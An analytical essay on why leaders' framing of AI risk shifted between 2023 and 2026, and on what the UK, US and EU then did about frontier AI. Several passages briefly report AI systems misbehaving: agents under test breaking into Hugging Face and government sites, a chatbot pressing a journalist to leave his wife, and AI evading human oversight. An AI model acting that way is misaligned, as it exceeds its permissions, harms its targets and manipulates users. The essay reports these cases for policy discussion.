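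In his speech that day, Emmanuel Macron argued that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". Lula could have made the same argument, but Macron also accepted that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France meant to take part, which very few of the countries in the hall could do.

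### Does sharing AI conflict with controlling it?

Some officials have suspected that talk of catastrophe pushes their own concerns aside. In 2023 Olatunbosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, told a meeting in New York that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI to raise living standards at the same pace as the West. He added that "even the conversation on governance has been led from the West". Time at a summit is limited, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for electricity or data in African languages.

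The remedies can also conflict. People who fear catastrophic misuse want to limit who can obtain the most capable models, while people who fear exclusion want to spread the technology. The Global Digital Compact encourages open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. These may be the only affordable way for a university in Lilongwe to do serious research. But nobody can recall a model once it is public, so if it turned out to help people make a biological weapon, the harm would be permanent. Strict licensing, on the other hand, could lock in the current AI leaders' advantage.

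This conflict is narrower than it looks, because most of what poorer countries ask for doesn't require frontier AI. Rose Nakasi, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, told AP how her team attaches phones to microscopes and uses AI to find malaria in blood samples in places without enough pathologists. This doesn't require a model that can plan a cyberattack, and no sensible limit on frontier AI would affect it.

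A government that has its own experts and enough computing power to test a foreign model depends less on the company that made it and is better placed to notice if the model is dangerous. This capacity is useful under either frame, so sharing the means to examine frontier models raises few of the difficulties of sharing the means to build them.

Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan all signed the September 2026 Call, which asked for frontier AI to be controlled without widening the gap in access. Their leaders' earlier speeches suggest that they signed for different reasons.

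- Kazakhstan had asked in 2024 for both equitable access to technology and a UN-led office to deal with AI's risks. In 2025 its president wanted to close gaps in AI capacity and to have universal guardrails for safety. The Call was close to what his government already wanted.
- Kenya had warned in 2024 that military AI was making arms control harder, and had asked for affordable finance for development. It had also signed the Bletchley Declaration.
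- South Africa had spoken mostly about technology transfer and about mining communities sharing in the benefits of their minerals. It had not signed at Bletchley, so the Call was the biggest step for its government.

Their signatures are good evidence that a government can accept both frames at once, and Yunus had already raised both in a single speech, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would choose between them. The Call did not commit anyone to spending money or giving up a model, so leaders could support both control and access without sacrificing either. They would face a harder choice if an international body wanted to restrict a powerful open model that hospitals and schools in Nairobi already relied on.

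## What drove the changes?

The leaders who changed their language in 2023, 2025 and 2026 may not have shared a single reason, just as Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa apparently had different reasons for signing the same appeal. Six explanations cover most of what journalists, officials and critics have suggested. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest evidence and shows what we would expect to have happened if each was the main cause.

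| Explanation | When leaders should change | Who should change | Fit in 2023 | Fit in 2025 | Fit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by company heads | Soon after private meetings | Leaders who meet them | Strong for Britain | Weak | Moderate |
| Rivalry or electoral gain | When a rival moves, or a deal or election is near | Leaders with an industry to build or votes to win | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
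| Incidents | Soon after AI does harm | Leaders of the countries harmed | None | None | Strong on timing |
| Warnings from scientists | Soon after a prominent warning | Leaders who take scientific advice | Moderate | Poor | Moderate |
| Visible jumps in capability | After each striking new model | All leaders at about the same time | Moderate | Poor | Moderate |
| Public opinion | After voters change their minds | Elected leaders with worried voters | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

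Timing alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Rishi Sunak's meeting with three company heads, the extinction statement and his announcement of the Bletchley summit all fell between mid-March and June 2023, so almost any explanation can be matched to an event. Two events may also share a cause. If GPT-4 alarmed the scientists and the prime minister separately, their warning would come before his speech without having influenced it. There have also been only three changes, and they are not independent, because leaders hear each other's speeches.

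Better evidence comes from people who took part in the decisions, and from comparing leaders who faced the same technology. But participants tend to give flattering accounts, and two leaders always differ in more than one way.

### Access by company heads

Sunak has given the most direct account of any leader's motives. In May 2026 he said on *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, that "a particular moment" had led to the Bletchley summit: his Downing Street meeting with Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman (episode *AI's Mythos Moment*). He recalled them telling him that the technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that political leaders should start preparing for its risks, which would arrive during his time in office. He said he thought about it that night and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something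 about this."

The dates support his account. In March, a white paper from his government had treated existential risk as just one example of a low-probability risk, and he announced the summit about two weeks after the meeting. He also recalled that some people in government were nervous about organising a summit on a new subject in six months, which suggests the push came from him.

But Sunak has reasons to remember it this way. He now advises both Anthropic, whose chief executive was at the meeting, and Microsoft, whose president was interviewing him. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, Britain's watchdog on former ministers' jobs, considered the paid Anthropic post in *Business Appointment Application* (2025) and found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting it. Apart from large events, he had met the company once, at the May roundtable,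 and he said he would give his pay to charity. These facts largely answer the suspicion that the job was a reward, but they don't rule out that he prefers an account in which his current employers behaved responsibly.

Company heads' access to Joe Biden had a limited effect on how he framed AI risk. Altman and Amodei visited the White House twenty days before they visited Downing Street, yet Biden only touched on the fear of machines escaping control. In June 2023 he told Air Force Academy graduates that some scientists worried AI could overtake human thinking and planning, and in September he told the UN that people must govern the technology rather than let it govern them. His staff described other influences. According to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images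 of himself and his dog, and hearing software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden then made labelling AI content a priority, and he worried about older people receiving scam calls in a relative's voice. He also believed the government had acted too late on social media.

Reed had sought out worrying advice himself. In spring 2023 he invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Harris's colleagues to the White House, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed was beginning to think the public might not be alarmed enough.

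Reed also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that even if Biden had not been concerned before, he "saw plenty more to worry about", which is a weaker claim than that the film led to an executive order. The film opened in July 2023, two months after Biden had told the company heads that their work carried "enormous danger". Biden's speeches did not obviously change after he saw it, and still dealt mostly with fakes, fraud and, later, weapons.

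Contact with the heads of AI companies explains when leaders take up AI risk better than it explains what they say about it. Keir Starmer had Hassabis as an adviser and still called being left behind the "far bigger risk". Donald Trump has known several company heads for years but calls their fears a hoax.

In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office linked Andy Burnham's warning to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and company heads "over recent days". Those conversations may explain why he sounded much more urgent about AI that improves itself. They cannot have started his interest in AI, because he had already promised at his party's conference to put it "centre stage" at the G20 (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

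### Rivalry, money and votes

In October 2023 Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Prime Minister Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). White also called AI "a new class of challenge", so he was not suggesting that the fear was fake, only that it was not Sunak's sole reason for choosing the subject.

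White's reason is compatible with Sunak's. The meeting may explain why Sunak wanted a summit, and the G7's work may explain why he focused it on catastrophic risk rather than copyright or bias.

Britain also stood to gain from the summit. Having left the EU, it had no vote on the AI Act, and its AI industry was far smaller than America's. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices within the previous year. Sunak later told the Advisory Committee that technology was a core part of his government's growth strategy, and a summit that flattered the companies without regulating them suited that strategy.

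There is less evidence that electoral gain drove the changes. Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO Media (2023) that Sunak "needed this AI summit to project success at home". Conner was an outsider describing what Sunak might gain, so his remark is not evidence of why Sunak acted. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggested that Sunak would have been pleased with television coverage about driverless cars and possible cancer cures, which would not have helped a prime minister trying to win votes by frightening people.

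Rivalry fits the shift in 2025 much better. This is the clearest case of leaders' language changing while the technology stayed the same. Biden spoke of AI's "profound" risks in his farewell address on 15 January, and Trump signed his order on AI "dominance" eight days later. No new model could account for the difference, and both men had the same scientists, companies and voters to listen to.

But rivalry with China does not fully explain the contrast, because Biden had also insisted that America must lead. The two presidents disagreed about whether safety rules would help or hurt. Sunak told Smith that the new administration seemed to regard any focus on safety as "somehow antithetical to the growth and the opportunities of AI". No insider has yet given an account of Trump's private reasoning as detailed as Sunak's or Reed's, so the best evidence is his and J. D. Vance's public statements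 that they wanted to win.

Ursula von der Leyen held the same office throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the shifts in her framing. In 2023 she quoted the extinction statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, three weeks after Trump had hosted the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project. That shift is consistent with European fear of falling behind. In September 2026 she signed the Call for Control.

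By 21 September 2026 every government had access to the same news about models, break-ins and warnings, so none of these can explain by itself why some leaders signed the Call and others did not. The United States, China and Britain, which have most of the leading developers, did not sign. Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, told the broadcaster NRK that there was no alternative to diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries held the research frontier, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported. A government with no frontier company to regulate has to ask for international rules, whereas one that has such a company can regulate it at home and has more to lose from inspectors.

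The pattern is imperfect. Canada and Germany signed despite having their own AI companies, and most countries without any did not sign. France did not sign either, but seven weeks later it organised its own appeal, which described the dangers in more detail.

Britain also had trade reasons for caution. Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, the day after the launch. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that the two governments had partly revived talks on a technology agreement, and that the United States was threatening 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduced digital taxes. American companies had announced much of a £31 billion investment package alongside the original deal. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported pressure on him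 to sign. The trade talks gave him a motive to refuse, but nobody has shown that he acted on it, and ten weeks later he asked for international guardrails anyway.

### Incidents

Incidents cannot explain the change in 2023, because none that year was comparable to the attack on Hugging Face. The best-known scare that spring came from a Microsoft chatbot that tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife, which was unsettling but not serious enough to justify a summit.

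In 2026, by contrast, the leaders themselves cited incidents. In the text published by the President of Finland, they mentioned recent actions by AI systems first, and then the warnings of scientists and executives. This is good evidence of the reasons they were willing to give in public, and the timing is consistent with those reasons.

Several of the most striking incidents became public too late to explain the Call. Australia disclosed the attack on its government website on 23 September, and reports about American and Canadian government sites followed on 25 September and 1 October. The Australian and Canadian prime ministers had signed on 21 September, so the AI agents' attacks on their governments could have prompted them to sign only if they knew before the public did. The later reports could still have influenced Burnham, and Breese lists them among the pressures on his government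 to legislate.

The United States is the main exception to the idea that leaders change their minds after their country is attacked. The agents had attacked an American company and reportedly American government sites, but Trump continued to reject international rules. He, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb each saw the event as a reason for what they already preferred. Trump treated AI companies that misbehave as a matter for the Justice Department, while Støre and Stubb saw a problem of control.

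### Warnings from scientists

Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after the pause letter. Until then, he told reporters for an article carried by ITPro Today, "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. He was defending the EU's approach against a rival British one, and he exaggerated. In 2021, the British government had already promised to take the long-term risk of misaligned AGI seriously.

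The extinction statement cannot have been the cause either, because Downing Street first mentioned existential threats six days before the statement came out. It mainly gave Sunak and von der Leyen a sentence to quote.

Warnings alone were not enough to move leaders, who did not respond to Stephen Hawking in 2014 or to the report that Yoshua Bengio's team delivered just before the Paris summit.

Scientists inside government seem to have more influence. Burnham's warning closely followed a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Sunak set up in 2023. Sunak said he was pleased that the next government had kept some of his team. The alarm of 2023 probably helped to produce the alarm of 2026 by leaving in place people whose job was to look for dangers and report them to the prime minister.

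### Visible jumps in capability

Leaders probably would not have given the speeches they gave in 2023 without ChatGPT. But they do not seem to have simply become more worried as models improved. Most leaders sounded calmer at the Paris summit than at Bletchley, even though the models were much better by then.

A jump in capability can also increase the fear of losing to a rival country. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, at a much lower reported cost. It was the most visible advance of that winter, and many Western politicians took it as proof that China was catching up. They could instead have worried that powerful models were becoming cheap and widely available, but they were already used to framing AI as a competition.

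In 2026 the equivalent was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company restricted its release. In May, four months before the Call, Sunak and Smith discussed it as a turning point. By November Burnham's office was saying that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

Better models were probably necessary for the changes in 2023 and 2026. But they cannot explain why Biden and Trump disagreed, or why Norway signed and Britain did not, because everyone was looking at the same models.

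### Public opinion

Two American polling series cover the periods when leaders' framing changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes results since 2021 for a question about whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. YouGov asked in April 2023, and several times since, how concerned people were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The YouGov column combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

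| Survey date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the late 2024 figure from a MarketingProfs report, and both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). Pew worded its 2021 question slightly differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks.

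Public opinion is a plausible explanation for the changes in 2023. Concern about AI in the Pew series rose by 14 points in about eight months, and several leaders changed their language during that period. Nearly half of Americans were already worried about extinction from AI in April, before any national leader had endorsed that worry, so they cannot have simply picked it up from politicians. They may have picked it up from newspapers, which had been reporting on the pause letter for several days.

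The evidence that public opinion drove the 2025 change is mixed. Worry about extinction had fallen ten points by December 2024, shortly before leaders began to emphasise opportunity. But concern as measured by Pew barely moved and was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, so it cannot explain two changes of direction. And while Trump and Vance were promising a golden age, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, according to YouGov.

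By September 2026 Americans had divided by ideology over AI's risks. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. In the same month, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump therefore faced less pressure from his own side than a Democrat would have. But voters often take their opinions from politicians they already like, so Trump may have influenced Republican opinion rather than the reverse.

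Even so, Trump's position was unpopular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published eight days after his UN speech, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The survival question asked about a potential threat, which is milder than YouGov's question about the end of the human race, so the 73 per cent does not prove that concern rose suddenly. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents (33 per cent), which is closer to Biden's emphasis than to Støre's.

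All these polls are American, while the leaders who changed most in 2026 were mainly European. At the New Delhi summit, Sunak said that India showed "enormous optimism and trust" towards AI while Western countries were anxious, according to Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026). That might help explain why Narendra Modi sounded more hopeful than European leaders, but it is one politician's impression, and a lasting difference between countries would not explain why leaders changed when they did.

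### Did companies use extinction to steer regulation?

A more suspicious version of the access explanation is that company heads talked about extinction to get the regulation they wanted. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to enormous future dangers, which make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the makers of the technology can control it.

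His evidence is that executives who signed the pause letter did not pause, and that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds after quoting the extinction statement. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan.

The incentives he describes were real, because the EU was negotiating the AI Act at the time, but some of his historical claims are questionable. He writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House discussed human extinction that year and decided it should not affect policy. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were two of more than 350 signatories. He also says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission made its main proposal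 to loosen it in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

Defenders of the warnings reply that independent scientists raised the danger first. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener did so before any AI company existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they may still have helped spread it. Sunak himself says that the people who persuaded him ran AI companies.

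The other common reply is that companies have often fought the rules that such fears produce. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were backing super PACs (American campaign funds that can raise unlimited money). These groups were attacking AI safety campaigners as "doomers", and an industry that depended on fear of extinction would be unlikely to fund such attacks.

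This is a good reply to the claim that the industry had a single strategy, but it is weaker when the claim is about a particular company. A company might welcome fear that leads to voluntary promises but oppose fear that leads to a law. The best test is whether it supports a specific binding rule that would cost it money. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus, which is more moderate than its journalist's headline.

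In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation, that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Some of this influence is easy to document. According to the Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. But the big rise in concern in Pew's surveys came in 2023, before that programme existed.

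Kayser-Bril and Sacks both infer motives from who paid or who benefited. There is good evidence that company heads and campaigners influenced what leaders talked about, but much less evidence that either group was insincere.

### Policy windows and threats to survival

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a way to combine the six explanations. Kingdon argued that a subject reaches the top of a government's agenda when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. He called this brief opportunity a *policy window*.

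By 2023 ChatGPT had made the risks of AI visible, government testing was an inexpensive proposal, and Sunak wanted an international role. By January 2025 the risks were better documented and the testing institutes existed, but Trump's election had changed the politics. In 2026 the break-ins and the UN's annual meeting created another opportunity for action, and Støre and Stubb had a text ready.

Kingdon's theory explains why leaders can ignore a warning one year and quote a similar one later. Its weakness is that a researcher who already knows what happened can nearly always find the conditions the theory requires. Burnham's plan for the G20 will be a fairer test because the outcome is still unknown. He has a proposal and will have a platform in 2027, so if Kingdon is right, his success should depend more on American politics than on further evidence of danger.

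*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory of *securitisation*. In this theory, a leader declares that something threatens a community's survival and uses this to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The leader succeeds if the audience accepts it. Governments justified closing schools and borders this way during the Covid pandemic.

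Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted a warning of human extinction, but Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and von der Leyen asked for a law that was already going through the European Parliament. Biden, who avoided the word "extinction", went further than either. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make leading developers share their safety-test results with the government, as Boak and O'Brien reported.

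Trump also took unusual measures, but to speed up AI development, because the threat he had in mind was losing the AI race. He declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and three days later he told business leaders at Davos that he would use emergency powers to get power plants built quickly for AI data centres.

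## Did policy follow the words?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act. It was the most forceful response by any leader to the warnings of 2023, but a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

### The United States

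The order's main reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government their training plans, their measures to protect the finished weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

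This was consistent with Biden's hope, expressed in May 2023, that company heads would "educate us". By the end of October he had required companies to give the government some of that information. No federal rule has replaced his order, but a 2025 California law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Trump kept the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had announced during the Bletchley summit, but his officials renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director resigned after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre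 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, put its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to work at the White House under Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The move could give the testers more influence over decisions such as the delay to Mythos, but it also makes it harder for them to publish a finding that embarrasses the president. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a president, and policy has followed his words quite closely.

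### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute has been much better funded. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without giving a period. The Prime Minister's Office has cited £500 million, but that also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

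Three prime ministers have funded the institute, but none has given it legal powers over companies. It therefore relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explain that this does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release or hears about incidents, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's.

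The MPs had a recent example in Anthropic, which had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies' next models would also bypass the institute. Narayan announced on 12 October that access would continue after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) called a White House hold. So the institute depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies. A Foreign Office minister said on 3 December, in the written parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment.

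Britain still has no frontier AI law. Sunak declined to rush into one. Starmer's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but he never introduced a bill. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come first, and his government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

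Narayan had gone further at the Labour Party conference in September, claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law prevented the training. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this was an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain would also not protect people there from a system built in California.

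On 6 December, six days after Burnham's warning, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He suggested that "Pass a law and these risks will go away" was too easy an answer (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

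The events of September make that fear credible, but there is some evidence on the size of the risk. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a binding law for frontier models and Britain does not, yet the difference is four percentage points, and other European rules may account for part of it. These figures cover public releases, and a company might react differently to a demand for early access.

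### A British power that arrived before the speech

On 19 October 2026, six weeks before Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point, his government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from attack. According to Smith, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. If a power company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law.

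Smith opposes the clause and may have described it in its broadest form. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it more mildly, as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation still to come. But the government was considering more than hacking. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had said that ministers would consider using the bill against loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", and would look at how to identify and report near misses.

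Here policy was ahead of the leader's rhetoric. Burnham has presented domestic legislation as a step to take after an international agreement, but his ministers were already seeking powers over foreign developers. When MPs asked him about an AI bill, he acknowledged that the cyber bill offered a way to add requirements but said it did not fully deal with the problem. The government has also asked Parliament for a power to compel tests, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position that compulsory testing would be counter-productive. The cyber bill had not become law when Burnham spoke.

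### The European Union

Von der Leyen asked for the AI Act in the same speech in which she quoted the extinction statement. In November 2023, within three weeks of endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Negotiators kept the binding rules, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

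The EU AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

| | Biden's order | EU AI Act | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers test? | No, but they had to report results | Yes | No |
| Must they report serious incidents? | No | Yes | No |
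| Highest fine for breaking the model rules | None in the order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | In force; the Commission can enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary |

Developers have had to follow the model rules since 2 August 2025, but those whose models were already on sale have until August 2027. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The code is much closer to von der Leyen's warning than the Act's original rules on uses such as hiring and policing.

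Those older rules, due to apply from August 2026, are the ones the EU has delayed. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to apply them from December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

The delay gives some support to Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of extinction pushes present harms aside. Job applicants rejected by biased hiring software will wait longer for protection, while the duties aimed at catastrophe stayed on schedule. But the Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the cost to European businesses. The fear of falling behind, which von der Leyen had stressed in Paris, explains the delay better than fear of extinction does.

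The Act is also written mainly for models that companies place on the European market, which leaves a gap for systems under test, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. British MPs identified the same weakness in their own country's rules, listing controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps.

### What the declarations produced

International commitments have led to a good deal of research and discussion, and to very little that a company must obey.

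| Commitment | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared scientific report (Bletchley, 2023) | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Government testing before release (Bletchley, 2023) | Testing in several countries, mostly with the companies' consent |
| A network of safety institutes (Seoul, 2024) | Working since November 2024 |
| Thresholds for severe risks (Seoul ministers, 2024) | No thresholds agreed between governments |
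| A UN scientific panel and dialogue (Global Digital Compact, 2024) | A panel of 40 experts, which warned of failing safeguards in September 2026, and a mandate for yearly talks |
| A US–China channel for incidents (Washington, 2026) | Announced, without a public definition of an incident |
| Comparable published evaluations (Paris Call, 2026) | Too early to judge |

No declaration has produced a binding limit on how capable a model may become, or a system for verifying what companies say about their models. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, sets no such limit either.

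Verification is difficult even with a willing company. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. These findings bear directly on Burnham's fear of AI that improves itself. Liam Byrne, whose committee is studying the subject, asked about the redactions in METR's report.

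Anthropic refused to let the committee see the missing passages. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, explained in a letter to Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is serious, because a leak could speed up the race that worries everyone. But an international inspectorate would need the same information, and some of the governments behind it would be rivals.

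### What the 2026 Call would need

The signatories of the September Call wanted testing to be mandatory. Congress is the obvious body to require it, because most of the leading developers are American. The EU has partly done so by making developers evaluate their most capable models and letting the Commission demand access to them. Elsewhere, a law would need to give independent testers a right of access, require evidence of safety before release, and let somebody halt a release when the evidence is poor. All three are on the British MPs' list of gaps.

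Incident reporting requires less of governments. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, require companies to report such incidents, and choose an office to receive the reports. The EU already has a definition and a reporting requirement that other signatories could copy. Someone would also have to pay for sharing expertise with every region.

UN members could found a new institution by a majority vote, without the United States or China. It could hold meetings and publish standards, but it would need American and Chinese consent to verify anything important. If the United States consented by treaty, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. The institution would also need verification methods that are still unfinished. The Cabinet Office calls AI verification an "emerging field" and has promised details of how it will support it in the coming months.

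### Substitute for action, or preparation for it?

On one view, leaders give alarmed speeches instead of acting. A leader who warns of extinction looks serious, gets a summit and publicity, and can leave AI companies unregulated. Britain fits this view well. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and Burnham warned of a tipping point in 2026, but no prime minister introduced a frontier AI bill in that time. The binding European law, meanwhile, began in 2021 as a response to ordinary harms, before any leader had given a speech about extinction.

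The other view is that warnings create institutions that make later action possible. Britain is also the best evidence for this view. Sunak's institute survived two changes of prime minister and wrote the letter behind Burnham's warning. Without the institute, ministers seeking powers to inspect developers would have had few people able to carry out inspections. Narayan made a similar point about nineteenth-century factory laws, which achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. His example also supports legislation, because the inspectors had laws to enforce.

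Neither view accounts for the possibility that an institution becomes a reason not to act. The institute's early access to models is valuable, and officials now fear losing it if Britain regulates. The American centre shows a different weakness, since a new administration can rename a testing body set up by the previous one and take over its management.

Law has so far lasted better than leaders' rhetoric. Between 2023 and 2026, von der Leyen shifted her emphasis from extinction risk to investment and then back to control, but the AI Act's duties for the most capable models took effect on the dates legislators had set. The test for Britain is whether the powers in the cyber bill survive the consultation, and whether ministers use them the next time a company declines to submit a model.
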